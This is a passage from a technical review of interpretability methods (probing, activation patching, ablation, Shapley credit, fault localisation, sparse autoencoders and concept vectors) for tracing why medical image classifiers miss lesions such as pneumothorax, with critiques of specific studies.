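| Qwen2.5-VL | 0% | 0.586 | 0.545 | 0.716 |

Kale and Bajwa conclude that the two failing models represent pneumothorax more weakly and also suppress it at the output. The ChestX-ray14 figures mainly support the claim of weaker representation. In both models, the answer scores were too low to produce a "yes", but they ranked the scans slightly better than the probe did, so there is no sign that the output discarded information the probe could read.

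In Lingshu and MedGemma, pneumothorax was easiest to decode in the later layers. In Qwen2.5-VL it was easiest to decode at layer 1, with an AUROC of 0.634, and the signal then appeared to fade. But picking the best of many layers after seeing the results exaggerates the peak AUROC. When Kale and Bajwa chose the layer without using the test cases, the AUROC fell to 0.578, which is within the last layer's confidence interval of 0.507 to 0.583. The evidence that the signal faded is therefore weak, at least on this dataset.

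The probes may also be partly detecting chest drains rather than pneumothorax. On pneumothoraces without a visible drain, the AUROC of Lingshu's last-layer probe fell to 0.598, and those of the two failing models fell to 0.411 and 0.421, no better than guessing. There were only 92 such cases, and a model rather than a radiologist had identified them. Kale and Bajwa regard SIIM-ACR as the decisive test because its outlines confirm that each pneumothorax is present, but patients with a confirmed pneumothorax can also have drains, so the outlines don't rule out this explanation. However, removing the direction in the activations that best predicted a drain changed the AUROC by at most 0.067, which suggests that the probes don't rely heavily on drains.

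### Why decodable does not mean used

*MedProb* (2026) compares probes with the answers that vision-language models give to medical questions. For Qwen2.5-VL on a set of pathology questions, probes on the last ten layers averaged 82% accuracy, against 62% for the model's answers. The gap suggests that those layers contained information that the model's answers did not reflect, but the comparison favours the probes because they learned from labelled examples and the model answered without any.

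Even in a fair comparison, a probe that flags a missed lesion at layer 8 shows that the information was available there, but not that the classifier would have reported the lesion if the signal had been stronger. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses. Sharkey and colleagues warn that probes detect correlations rather than causal variables.

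### Reading an intermediate state through the final head

In a transformer, an investigator can also apply the network's own final step to an earlier layer. Many vision transformers add a class token, an extra list of numbers that gathers information from all the patches. The classification head, the last weighted sum, computes the logit from this token. Since each layer adds its results to a running state of fixed size, the head can read the token after any layer l:

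zₗ = w · N(cₗ) + b

Here cₗ is the class token after layer l, N is the rescaling that the network normally applies before the head, and w and b are the head's weights and bias. Language-model researchers call this method the logit lens.

Suppose the readout for a missed scan is −1.8 after layer 4, +0.4 after layer 8 and −0.3 after layer 12. The early layers seem to have built up evidence for the disease, and the last four seem to have outweighed it. If the readout for a similar detected lesion keeps rising after layer 8, the last four layers are worth examining more closely.

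The readout needs no training, but the head was trained only on the final state, so it may misread how earlier layers represent a lesion. The tuned lens, a variant, adds a small trained correction for each layer. *CRAFT* (Zhu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses it to follow how medical vision-language models come to prefer one answer over another. In most convolutional networks, the head can't read earlier layers at all because they have a different number of channels.

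### Activation patching

Probes and readouts leave the computation unchanged, so neither can show what would have happened if a layer had responded differently. Activation patching can:

1. Run the network on the contrast case and store its activations.
2. Run it on the missed scan and record the logit.
3. Run the missed scan again, but at one layer replace some of its activations with the stored ones.
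4. Let the remaining layers compute a new logit.

The restoration fraction is

(z_patched − z_miss) / (z_contrast − z_miss)

A value of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it closed the whole gap. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the same ratio, calling the numerator the indirect effect and the denominator the total effect. Values below 0 or above 1 are possible and worth reporting. The ratio becomes unstable when the gap is tiny.

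A high fraction doesn't guarantee a detection. If the miss has a logit of −6 and the contrast case has a logit of +1, a fraction of 0.8 raises the miss's logit only to −0.4, which is still below a threshold of 0.

In the invented classifier with a four-cell grid, the missed case has a logit of −0.3 and the detected case without a drain has a logit of 0.8. Copying the lesion cell from the detected case into the missed case raises the missed case's logit to 0.6, a restoration fraction of 82%. Copying the other three cells instead raises it only to −0.1, a restoration fraction of 18%.

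Copying all four cells would restore 100%, because the later layers receive their input only from the state at this layer. If that entire state comes from the contrast case, they must produce the contrast case's output. This is true at every layer, so copying whole layers can't identify the layer where the evidence is lost. An informative patch covers only part of the state, such as the lesion's positions or what one block of the network adds. The same procedure works for a single neuron or attention head.

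*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) tests partial patches on pairs of photographs, such as a yellow banana and a blue one. Copying only the states at text positions changed at most 2% of the answers in nine vision-language models. Copying only those at image positions kept 97% to 101% of the full effect in some models, but only 70% in Qwen2-VL, apparently because some of the visual information had moved to the text positions.

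The two runs use identical weights, so every difference between them starts in the pixels. Patching traces the route by which that difference reaches the output, so a block with a high restoration fraction lies on the route but may not be defective. The evidence that a layer is at fault is stronger if probes can detect the lesion in the activations before that layer but not after it, and if this happens in misses but not in detected lesions of similar size and contrast.

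### Finding an aligned pair

Patching requires two inputs whose parts correspond. This is easy with sentences because a researcher can replace one word and leave the others in place. Two patients' X-rays rarely line up, so copying the activations from one lesion's position could insert activations from lung tissue where the other patient has a rib.

Many studies create the second image by adding noise to the first. This keeps the two images aligned, but it disturbs the whole image rather than just the lesion. The noisy copy is also a poor contrast for a miss, because it isn't a detected case. *V-SEAM* (2025) instead edits chosen objects, attributes or relations in a photograph.

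For a missed lesion, the natural pair of images for activation patching is the original scan and a copy with the lesion's contrast raised just enough for the classifier to report it, leaving every pixel outside the lesion unchanged. If an autoencoder or diffusion model made the edit, it is better to pair the edited copy with an unedited reconstruction from the same model, provided that the classifier still misses the lesion in that reconstruction. Patching between the edited copy and the original scan would also transfer changes caused by the reconstruction.

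The investigator then has to map the lesion's outline onto each layer's grid. In a vision transformer, the obvious choice is to copy the patches that overlap the outline. In a convolutional network, neurons just outside the outline also respond to the lesion, so the copied region needs a margin. In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) remove misleading cues from photographs and discard any pair in which the edit fails, substantially alters other content or leaves obvious artefacts.

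### What layer-by-layer patching has found

No published study appears to have patched activations in a medical image classifier between a missed lesion and a detected version of the same lesion. The closest is *X-Edit* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which traces errors in vision transformers that classify medical images, including images of blood cells, skin lesions and retinas.

For each misclassified image, the researchers added noise to the patches and ran the network 32 times. They then restored one layer's activations from the original run and measured how far the probability of the correct label recovered. Because the original run also gave the wrong output, the method finds layers that carry the remaining support for the correct label, rather than layers where support was lost. It also covers all errors, not just false negatives.

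Liu, Zhou and colleagues then made small changes to the weights of the three layers with the largest recovery. On skin lesions, these changes corrected 92 of 93 errors and lowered accuracy on other images by one percentage point. But they varied only the number of layers they edited and did not compare editing the traced layers with editing others, so the repair doesn't show that the tracing found the right layers.

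CRAFT provokes errors in medical vision-language models and then patches the models. In one example, an X-ray clearly shows pneumonia, but the accompanying text mentions that the patient has no cough, and the model answers "non-pneumonia". Zhu, Zeng and colleagues copied layer outputs from a run without the misleading text and found the largest effect in layers 12 to 17 of one model and 14 to 20 of another. Because the effect varied between layers, the patch can't have covered the entire state. These errors come from conflicting text, which an image-only classifier never receives.

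The clearest comparison of probing and patching uses images much simpler than medical scans. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count black shapes on a blank background, which it did perfectly. They then deleted one of two shapes and copied activations between the model's runs on the original and edited images.

| What they copied | Where copying changed the count | What probes could read |
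|---|---|---|
| The deleted shape's position | Early layers | Little in early layers |
| A shape present in both images | Middle layers | The count only weakly in middle layers, but over 90% accuracy in the final ones |
| The class token | Final layers | The count with over 90% accuracy from the middle layers on |

In the middle layers, probes could read the count from the class token, but copying the token did not change the answer. Copying the positions of shapes did change it, even where probes could barely read the count there. Huang and Chang saw the same general pattern in 20 pairs of images. If a medical classifier behaves the same way, probing its middle layers could find information that has no effect there and miss activations that affect the output.

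Wang and Lu's experiments show how the lesion's positions might behave in such a test. They used photographs of birds and cars in which the background or a nearby object was a misleading cue. For each photograph, they made a matched version without the cue, then replaced the activations at the cue's position, one layer at a time. Their score, a restoration fraction in the opposite direction, measures how much of the cue's effect disappears.

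In both a convolutional network and a vision transformer, the replacement removed most of the effect in early layers but stopped working at a median depth of 57% to 66% of the way through the network. By then the cue's influence had spread to other positions. A missed lesion's restoration fraction may therefore fall with depth even if no layer has lost the evidence, so an investigator should run the same test on detected lesions for comparison. The depth at which replacement stops working may also differ for lesions, which are usually much smaller than the cues in these photographs.

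### Retraining one layer at a time

Another way to look for a faulty layer is to retrain some layers and freeze the rest, an approach made well known by *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2022). In that paper, retraining the first layers worked best when new images were blurred or noisy, while retraining the last layer worked best when the relation between misleading cues and labels had changed. However, the layer that is best to retrain is not necessarily the faulty one.

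A repair can work in a later layer than the one where the response was weak. In the invented classifier's missed case, the pleural line is faint, and the pleural-line channel, which comes before the last layer, has an average response of only 0.6. Raising that channel's weight in the last layer from 3 to 3.6 lifts the logit from −0.3 to +0.06, so the classifier reports the pneumothorax.

Correcting errors by changing only the last layer shows that the earlier layers supplied usable information. In Wang and Lu's comparison, a method that retrains only the last layer raised accuracy from 75.8% to 89.8% in the worst-performing group of bird photographs, and from 47.7% to 66.2% in the worst-performing group of car photographs.

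A repair can also fail because of the training data. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, studied an attention head that focused on text in the corner of 123 of 200 chest X-rays. Retraining the last two layers reduced this only to 122 images, and retraining all twelve reduced it to 121. Retraining all twelve could have changed the head itself, so freezing the wrong layers can't explain that result. Muhumuza and Kalenzi argue that the text correlated with the labels, so nothing in retraining discouraged the head from focusing on it, although they retrained on only 200 images.

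The training objective also matters. When Zhu, Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned two vision-language models to classify scans, allowing the image-processing layers to change made an average difference of less than 0.4 percentage points. But when they trained the image-processing layers of a related model alone as an ordinary classifier, accuracy on chest X-rays was 85%, against 70% for the complete model after fine-tuning.

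Retraining experiments are more informative about where evidence is lost when they use the same data and objective and differ only in which layers are retrained. If retraining the early layers corrects a group of misses and retraining the late layers doesn't, the late layers probably never received evidence they could use.

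## Which neurons or attention heads are responsible?

Tracing a miss to one layer still leaves hundreds of channels, or a dozen attention heads, as possible causes. Any of them may have failed to respond to the lesion, or may have lowered the score by responding to something else in the scan.

Ablation can find a component that lowered the logit, because the logit rises when the investigator switches that component off and runs the scan again. But switching off a component that failed to respond changes nothing, because it is already inactive. To find that kind of component, the investigator has to supply the missing activation, for example by activation patching.

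The table shows the results of both tests on the invented pneumothorax classifier. The classifier gives the missed case a logit of −0.3, and each cell shows how much that logit changes when the investigator alters one channel.

| Channel | Set to zero | Set to its value in the detected case with a drain | Set to its value in the detected case without a drain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural line | −1.8 | 0 | +0.9 |
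| Chest drain | 0 | +1.6 | 0 |
| Normal lung texture | +0.6 | +0.2 | +0.2 |

Ablation identifies the lung texture channel as a cause of the miss, because removing it raises the logit to +0.3 and the classifier then reports the pneumothorax. Ablating the drain channel has no effect, although restoring it closes 1.6 of the 1.8 logit gap. For the pleural line channel, ablation correctly shows that it supports the diagnosis, but not that a stronger response from it would also have prevented the miss.

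The result of an ablation also depends on the value that replaces the channel's activation. Later layers may rarely receive a zero from a given channel, so many researchers instead set the channel to its average over a collection of scans. This can partly restore the channel's signal rather than remove it. The drain channel averages 0.4 over the two detected cases, so setting it to that value would raise the missed case's logit by 0.8. Using an average over mostly healthy scans would raise the logit very little.

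As with layers, restoring a component doesn't prove that the error started there, because something earlier in the network may have caused its weak response. The search is most useful when it finds a place where a small difference in input becomes a large difference in output, such as a neuron whose input fell just short of the level needed to activate it.

### What a component responds to

Real channels have numbers rather than names like "pleural line". Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, names them by comparing where they respond with where people have outlined known objects:

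1. Run a large set of images and record the channel's activations at every position.
2. Find a level that only the strongest activations exceed, such as the top 1%.
3. On each image, mark the area A where the channel exceeds that level.
4. Compare A with the area B that people have outlined for a concept, using intersection over union, IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.
5. Name the channel after the concept with the highest IoU.

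Medical image collections rarely have outlines for every kind of tissue and finding, so Lu and Perer (2022), in *An Interactive Interpretability System for Breast Cancer Screening with Deep Learning*, let radiologists draw them as they work. They trained a convolutional network on 9,420 square patches from mammograms. Half of the patches came from areas that a radiologist had marked as suspicious. The network reached an AUROC of 0.943. When a radiologist draws around a feature, the program highlights every neuron in the last convolutional layer whose active area overlaps the drawing with an IoU above 0.2. The radiologist can then view the images that activate each neuron most strongly and name the neuron. Lu and Perer present the program as a prototype and did not test it with users.

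The program would need changes before it could help with a missed lesion. It lists only patches that the classifier flags as potentially malignant, so the missed lesion wouldn't be on the list. Drawing around the lesion would also retrieve only the neurons that responded to it, not the one that should have responded but didn't. An investigator could instead draw around a similar lesion that the classifier detected, note which neurons respond, and check those neurons on the missed scan. IoU is also a problem for small lesions. If a lesion covers 100 pixels and a neuron's active area covers 1,000, including the whole lesion, the IoU is only 0.1 and the program would not highlight the neuron.

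A name can also be wrong. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the hypothetical example of a neuron that researchers have named "lung opacity" but that really responds to a hospital's markings. They treat naming as a search for the concept most similar to the neuron's activity on a sample of images, and calculate how far the measured similarity can be from the true one. If the measure is AUROC, a fraction ρ of the n images shows the concept, and δ is the accepted risk of error, the difference is at most

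√[ln(2/δ) / (2ρ(1 − ρ)n)]

With δ at 5%, guaranteeing an error below 0.05 takes about 8,200 images for a concept that appears in 10% of them, but about 740,000 for one that appears in 0.1%. Comparing many candidate names requires even more images. These are worst-case figures, but AUROC was also much less accurate than IoU in simulations with a concept that appeared in 0.1% of images. This matters for false negatives because the classifier may have missed a lesion because lesions of that kind are rare.

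Yan and colleagues also tested how stable the neuron names are by repeating the search on 100 new samples drawn from the same images. In a network trained on everyday photographs, Network Dissection gave fairly consistent, concrete names. The names from CLIP-Dissect, which uses a network trained on images and text, varied more and were sometimes as abstract as "fostering". A stable name can still be wrong. If nearly every pneumothorax image in the sample shows a chest drain, a neuron that detects drains could be named "pneumothorax" every time.

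### Dividing the credit

Even a correct name doesn't establish that the component affected the output. For that, researchers calculate how much the logit depends on the component. Let aᵢ be the activation of component i in the missed scan, aᵢ* its activation in the contrast case and āᵢ its average over a reference collection. The two direct tests are:

Effect of ablation = z(aᵢ replaced by āᵢ) − z(miss)

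Effect of patching = z(aᵢ replaced by aᵢ*) − z(miss)

Testing each component requires a separate run of the network. Inception-v3, a convolutional network, has 17,216 channels before its last layer, so testing them all on one scan would take 17,216 runs.

A gradient can estimate the effect of patching for all of them at once:

Estimated effect of patching = (aᵢ* − aᵢ) × ∂z/∂aᵢ

Estimating the effects of patching from gradients requires one run on each scan and one backward pass. In the invented classifier, the estimate is exact because the last step is a weighted sum, and the drain channel's estimated effect is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. In deeper layers, the estimate can fail for the same reason as a gradient heatmap. Suppose a later neuron outputs ReLU(a − 0.5), where a is 0.3 in the miss and 1.2 in the contrast case. Patching raises that neuron's output from 0 to 0.7, but the gradient at 0.3 is zero,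 so the estimate is zero. Averaging the gradient over several steps, as integrated gradients does, reduces the error. The investigator can then check the estimates by patching the highest-ranked components directly.

These methods change one component at a time. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, apply the averaging behind SHAP to channels, so that each channel's credit reflects its effect in combination with others:

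φᵢ = average over random orders of [V(channels before i, and i) − V(channels before i)]

V is any measure of performance, calculated with every channel outside the brackets fixed at its average output. To estimate the credit, the program removes the channels one by one in random order and records how far V falls each time. It stops once the network barely works, and it concentrates further sampling on the channels whose place in the top group is still uncertain. For a network with 2,976 channels, ordinary sampling needed around 100,000 samples per channel, while this method needed fewer than 10,000 for most of them.

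Inception-v3's accuracy depended heavily on a few channels. Removing the ten highest-ranked channels lowered its accuracy on photographs from 74% to 38%, and removing 20 lowered it to 8%, whereas removing 20 random channels made no difference. Neuron conductance, a gradient method that extends integrated gradients to neurons, takes about as much computation, but twice as many of its top-ranked channels had to be removed for a similar loss of accuracy.

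Ghorbani and Zou also used the recall for a single class as V. Recall is the same as sensitivity, so this calculation could rank a medical classifier's channels by how much they help it detect a disease. Channels with negative credit would be those that, on balance, cause misses. For four classes of photographs, removing 40 channels made the network far worse at recognising the class but left its overall accuracy intact. One of the channels that mattered most for dumbbells responded to people with bare arms, so a channel can get high credit for responding to a shortcut rather than to the object itself.

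Like ablation, this ranking depends on removing channels, so it can't show that a channel failed to respond on a particular scan. A channel that missed one pneumothorax but responds to most others would still get high credit for the class. The formula can be adapted to a single miss by restoring channels in one layer instead of removing them. V is then the missed scan's logit after the chosen channels are set to their values in the contrast case, and the credits add up to the full difference between the two scans' logits.

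### When components act together

Suppose a missed scan's logit is 1.0 below the threshold, and restoring either of two components raises it by 0.6. Restoring one still leaves the logit 0.4 below the threshold, so the classifier misses the scan, but restoring both puts it 0.2 above. An investigator who restores one component at a time and checks only the decision would wrongly conclude that neither contributed to the miss.

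Shapley credit avoids this. Let V be 1 if the classifier reports the disease and 0 if it doesn't. V changes only when the second component is reached, whichever one that is. Each component comes second in half the possible orders, so each gets a credit of one half. Each changes the logit by 0.6 in either order, so recording the logit would have revealed both from the start.

The credit of one half is ambiguous, though. If the scan had been only 0.5 below the threshold, either component alone would have been enough. The first to be restored would then change the decision and the second would add nothing, which again gives each a credit of one half. To distinguish these situations, the investigator can calculate the interaction between the components:

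I = V(both) − V(A alone) − V(B alone) + V(neither)

It is +1 when the decision needs both components and −1 when either is enough.

Redundancy can also hide a component's effect on the logit. If a later neuron outputs the larger of two inputs and both equal 1, removing one leaves the output at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0. Removing one component at a time would therefore make both look unimportant. Testing every pair of components would reveal the redundancy, but Inception-v3 has about 148 million pairs. Testing only the pairs among the 20 components with the largest individual effects takes 190 runs, but it can miss redundant components whose individual effects are zero.

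### Methods borrowed from software debugging

Programmers have long narrowed down the location of a bug by running many tests, recording which lines of code each one executes, and looking first at the lines that failing tests execute often and passing tests execute rarely. *DeepFault* (Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen, 2019) applied this method to neural networks by treating each neuron as a line of code, which a test "executes" if the neuron's activation exceeds a set level.

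For each neuron, they count the failures on which it was active (Fₐ) or inactive (Fₙ) and the successes on which it was active (Sₐ) or inactive (Sₙ). Two of their three scores are

Tarantula = [Fₐ/(Fₐ + Fₙ)] / [Fₐ/(Fₐ + Fₙ) + Sₐ/(Sₐ + Sₙ)]

Ochiai = Fₐ / √[(Fₐ + Fₙ)(Fₐ + Sₐ)]

In a hypothetical set of 100 missed and 100 detected pneumothoraces, a neuron that responds to normal lung is active on 90 of the misses and 30 of the detections, so its Tarantula score is 0.75. A neuron that responds to the pleural line is active on 10 of the misses and 90 of the detections, so its score is only 0.10. This ranks it among the least suspicious neurons in the network, although its inactivity may explain most of the misses. Counting inactivity instead of activity would raise its score to 0.90, so an investigator who uses this method on false negatives should calculate both versions.

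Eniser and colleagues tested their scores on six small networks that classify handwritten digits or tiny colour photographs. Nobody knew which neurons were at fault, so they tested the scores indirectly. They slightly altered correctly classified images to increase the activations of the suspicious neurons, then measured how many images the network still got right. On one digit network, accuracy fell to 16% when they targeted the neuron with the highest Ochiai score and to 59% when they targeted a random one. The third score, D*, did no better than random selection on the photographs. The experiment shows that increasing these neurons' activations produces errors, but not that the neurons caused the network's original errors.

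Arachne, the method in *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sohn, Kang and Yoo, 2019), ranks the weights of the last layer rather than neurons. It looks for weights that score highly on both the gradient of the error with respect to the weight and the product of the weight and its input activation. Adjusting these weights corrected single misclassified images in 20% to 63% of attempts, depending on the network, while adjusting randomly chosen weights never did. This is reasonable evidence that the ranking finds weights that can change the outcome. But both measures include the input activation as a factor, so they are zero for every weight whose input comes from a neuron with zero activation.

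CARE, by Sun, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair*, comes closer to what a miss requires. It sets a neuron to a value β, runs many inputs and averages a measure y of the unwanted behaviour:

E[y | do(neuron = β)]

This would be an average restoration test if y were the amount by which missed scans fall short of the threshold and β were the neuron's usual activation on detected scans. Computing time grows in proportion to the number of neurons, and analysing a network of 139 neurons took two minutes on an ordinary computer. Sun and colleagues used CARE on unfair predictions from financial data, on aircraft collision avoidance, and on image classifiers with a backdoor, a hidden pattern that triggers a chosen wrong answer. In the image classifiers they examined only the final fully connected layers, so the results do not cover the convolutional layers, where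 a network would first respond to a lesion.

All three methods borrow from software debugging the assumption that some part is broken. A faulty line of code is a programmer's mistake, but Sohn and colleagues acknowledge that it is debatable whether a trained network contains faults in that sense. A neuron that does not activate on one faint lesion may work well on many others.

Later work has refined these ideas, mostly outside medicine. *Causality-Driven Neural Network Repair* (2025) reviews methods that intervene on neurons or input features. *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025) sorts 163 misclassified photographs by whether the error arose in the layers that extract features or in the final layers that choose a label. It checks the sorting by scrambling a few neurons in one part or the other, and describes the method as useful but imperfect.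 *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026) uses a version of SHAP to rank layers, then neurons within the suspicious layers. Its example is a photograph classifier with a backdoor, so the error has a definite cause to find, which an ordinary missed lesion may not have.

### An attention head that reads the corner of the X-ray

Muhumuza and Kalenzi carried out one of the few searches for a responsible component that used medical images. They examined ViT-Base/16, a general-purpose vision transformer trained on photographs, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. For all 144 heads, they measured how the class token's attention spread over the 196 patches of a chest X-ray.

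One measure was entropy, which is low when a head concentrates its attention on a few patches. Attention spread evenly over 196 patches has an entropy of 5.28, and heads in the first six layers averaged between 5.0 and 5.2. Three heads in layers 7 to 9 were below 3.0. One of them, head 10 in layer 8 (L8H10), put 34.6% of its attention on a single patch, compared with 12.4% for the next most concentrated of the 144 heads. On the first X-ray examined, that patch contained the text "D CLINO" in the top left corner.

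They then ran 200 X-rays from a public COVID-19 collection through the model. For each one, they divided the head's average attention to the nine patches in the top left corner by its average attention to 36 patches in the centre, and counted the head as focused on the corner if the ratio exceeded 2. This was true of 123 images, where the ratio averaged 57.5, compared with 0.77 in the rest. The paper reports this difference as highly significant, but the ratio defined the two groups, so they were bound to differ.

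The average ratio also exaggerates the effect, because the ratio becomes huge when the centre gets almost no attention. In the 123 images, each corner patch got 1.64% of the head's attention on average, about three times an even share, so the whole corner got about 15%. This is still a clear preference, but the 34.6% on a single patch is an extreme case.

To test whether the text drew the head's attention, Muhumuza and Kalenzi first covered the corner with uniform grey. Attention to the corner increased, apparently because the grey square stood out. They then used inpainting to fill the corner with texture from its surroundings, and attention to it fell in 158 of the 200 images. Attention to the lungs rose by a factor of 1.52 in the 123 affected images and barely changed in the others (a factor of 0.99). This is good evidence that the content of the corner controls where the head attends.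 Affected corners had more local contrast than the others but no more edges, so the head may respond to any high-contrast mark rather than specifically to text.

The same head favoured the corner in 158 of 200 X-rays from ChestX-ray14. Two other transformers each had a head that did so in at least 80% of the COVID-19 images. Retraining barely reduced this in the original 123 images. After Muhumuza and Kalenzi retrained all twelve layers, the head also favoured the corner in four images where it had not before.

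None of this shows that the head affects a diagnosis, so the researchers tested it by setting the head's output to zero in two transformers that other developers had trained to classify chest X-rays. They later repeated the test on the first classifier with all three low-entropy heads removed. The table shows how often the predicted label changed.

| Classifier and heads removed | Images where L8H10 reads the corner | Other images | p-value for the difference |
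|---|---|---|---|
| Five-class classifier, L8H10 | 4.9% | 5.2% | 0.340 |
| Pneumonia classifier, L8H10 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.435 |
| Five-class classifier, three heads | 9.8% | 11.7% | 0.532 |

Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that the network stores the text signal redundantly, in more components than they found, so removing a few has no visible effect. They argue that ordinary testing cannot detect such a shortcut, which might cause errors when a hospital with different markings starts using the classifier.

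That is possible, but a simpler explanation fits the results equally well, namely that the head hardly affects the diagnosis. A head can attend strongly to a corner and still pass on very little, because its contribution also depends on what it copies from there. The researchers reply that their inpainting test proves the signal is present, but the test proves only that the text influences the head's attention, not the output.

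The ablations don't establish which heads are responsible. The p-values compare images where the head attends to the corner with images where it doesn't, rather than the intact classifier with the ablated one. Removing the heads changed 5% and about 10% of the five-class classifier's labels, but without a similar test on randomly chosen heads, we can't tell whether that is a lot. The first comparison includes only ten changed labels, too few to detect a modest difference. The other two heads may not carry the text signal at all, since they were chosen for low entropy and the paper gives no corner ratios for them. The paper also doesn't report whether L8H10 attends to the corner in the two classifiers where it was removed.

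A more direct test would be to give the classifier the inpainted X-rays and see whether its diagnosis changes. Inpainting removes the text before any component can respond to it, so the test would work however many components carry the text signal. If the diagnosis stayed the same, the text would have no effect on it in these images, so redundancy could not be hiding one. If the diagnosis changed, it would be worth searching for more components. Muhumuza and Kalenzi already had the inpainted images but report only how they affected attention.

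The study did not measure false negatives either. Corner text could cause one if, for example, a hospital's label appeared mostly on healthy patients' scans in the training data. To find such cases, an investigator could take X-rays of diseased patients that a classifier missed, inpaint the text, and keep those it then classifies as diseased. The investigator could then copy L8H10's output from the run on the inpainted image into the run on the original to measure how much of the drop in the disease score passed through that head.

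## Do learned features explain misses better than neurons do?

Tracing a miss to a neuron explains little if the neuron responds to several unrelated things. Suppose a neuron responds to both pleural lines and skin folds. On a missed pneumothorax, it may be as active as usual because the patient has a skin fold, even though it barely responded to the pleural line.

The usual explanation is superposition, which Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025) describe in *MEDSAE*, a study of a chest X-ray model. A network can learn more patterns, or features, than a layer has neurons, so several features have to share the same neurons. Each feature then corresponds to a direction, a fixed combination of activity across neurons, rather than to one neuron. In this invented layer, two neurons represent three features:

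| Feature at full strength | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chest drain | 1 | 0 |
| Pleural line | 0 | 1 |
| Skin fold | 0.7 | 0.7 |

An activation of 0.7 in both neurons could come from a skin fold, or from a drain and a pleural line that are each at 70% strength. Sharing neurons still works if each feature is absent from most scans, because features that share neurons then rarely occur together.

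### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo this sharing. Researchers train it on the stored activations of one layer and leave the classifier unchanged. If h is the list of the layer's activations, then

u = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂u + b₂

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × Σᵢ uᵢ

The first line is the encoder, which turns the activations into a longer list of latents, u. The second is the decoder, which rebuilds the activations as a sum of fixed directions, one per latent, each multiplied by its latent's value. The loss penalises reconstruction errors and the total activity of the latents, and λ sets the balance between them. Some versions replace the activity penalty by keeping only the k largest latents and setting the others to zero.

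In the invented layer, the autoencoder can reconstruct the two activations perfectly either as a skin fold, with a total latent activity of 1, or as a drain and a pleural line, with a total of 1.4. The penalty therefore favours the skin fold, which is usually the right answer when features are rare. But if the patient really has a drain and a faint pleural line, the autoencoder still represents them as a skin fold, which hides the evidence of disease.

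### From a latent to a tested explanation

Latents come without names. Renzulli and colleagues name them automatically:

1. Collect the X-rays that activate a latent most strongly.
2. Ask MedGemma, a medical vision-language model, what these X-rays have in common.
3. Give MedGemma the proposed name and an equal mix of X-rays that do and don't activate the latent, and ask which ones match.
4. Use its accuracy to judge the name.

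This checks the name but not whether the latent affects the output. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test of that effect in a network that classifies aircraft photographs. The researchers encode the activations of the last convolutional stage, set one latent to zero at either its strongest position or all 49 positions, decode the result and run the rest of the network. As controls, they set a random latent to zero and, separately, encode and decode without changing any latents. The second control measures how much imperfect reconstruction alone changes the output.

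Ablation can't test a latent that is already silent, so for a miss the investigator would instead raise the latent to its value in the contrast case:

h′ = h + (uᵢ* − uᵢ) × dᵢ

Here uᵢ is the latent's activation in the miss, uᵢ* its activation in the contrast case and dᵢ its decoder direction. Adding only the latent's change to the original activations preserves whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. The investigator can then calculate a restoration fraction, as for a layer or channel.

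### Starting from concepts that people choose

A sparse autoencoder finds features first and leaves the naming until later. Concept activation vectors start with a concept that someone has chosen, such as irregular cell nuclei. Researchers collect images with and without the concept, then train a linear probe on one layer to tell them apart. The probe's weights form the concept vector, v. The effect of the concept on the disease logit z is its sensitivity:

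S = v · ∂z/∂h

A positive S means that slightly more of the concept would raise the logit. The TCAV score is the share of images in a class for which S is positive.

Many medical concepts are measurements rather than yes-or-no properties. In *Concept attribution*, Graziani, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2020) therefore fit a regression that predicts a measurement, such as the area of cell nuclei, from the activations. They suggest using about 30 images or more. To avoid overfitting, they average each channel over the image and penalise large weights. They apply the method to tissue slides and retinal images and report explanations consistent with clinical guidelines.

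An advantage of concept vectors for tracing false negatives is that a concept can have high sensitivity even when it is absent from the scan. But sensitivity alone may not distinguish a miss from a detection. In the invented pneumothorax classifier, the logit rises by 3 for each unit of pleural line on every scan, missed or detected. The investigator also needs v · h, which measures how strongly the layer represents the concept on a given scan. High sensitivity and a low v · h suggest that a stronger response to the concept would have helped. As with other gradient methods, sensitivity can be zero if a later neuron is far from activating.

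Nicolson (2024), in *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging*, identifies three ways concept vectors can mislead. A vector in one layer may have no equivalent in another. It may also depend on where the concept appeared in the example images. Finally, it may be entangled with a correlated concept. Nicolson studied this entanglement using artificial images in which red objects were increasingly likely to be triangles. Similarly, a pneumothorax vector could point partly towards chest drains if most of the example patients had one.

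Nicolson shows how these properties affect explanations of a melanoma classifier. He recommends making concept vectors for several layers, checking that related concepts have the expected relationships, and mapping where in the image each vector responds. He also developed TextCAVs, which builds a concept vector from a written phrase instead of labelled images, and used it to debug a chest X-ray classifier. But someone still has to think of the concept before testing it, whereas a sparse autoencoder may reveal one that nobody expected.

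### What latents have shown on medical images

In *Mammo-SAE*, Nakka (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on the last layer of Mammo-CLIP, a model trained on pairs of mammograms and radiology reports. The layer has 2,048 channels and the autoencoder has 16,384 latents. Nakka ranked the latents by their average activation on images with a finding and, separately, on images without it. Keeping only the top 10 from each ranking nearly restored the original AUROC in several tests on masses and suspicious calcifications. Deleting more than the top 10 made AUROC fall sharply.

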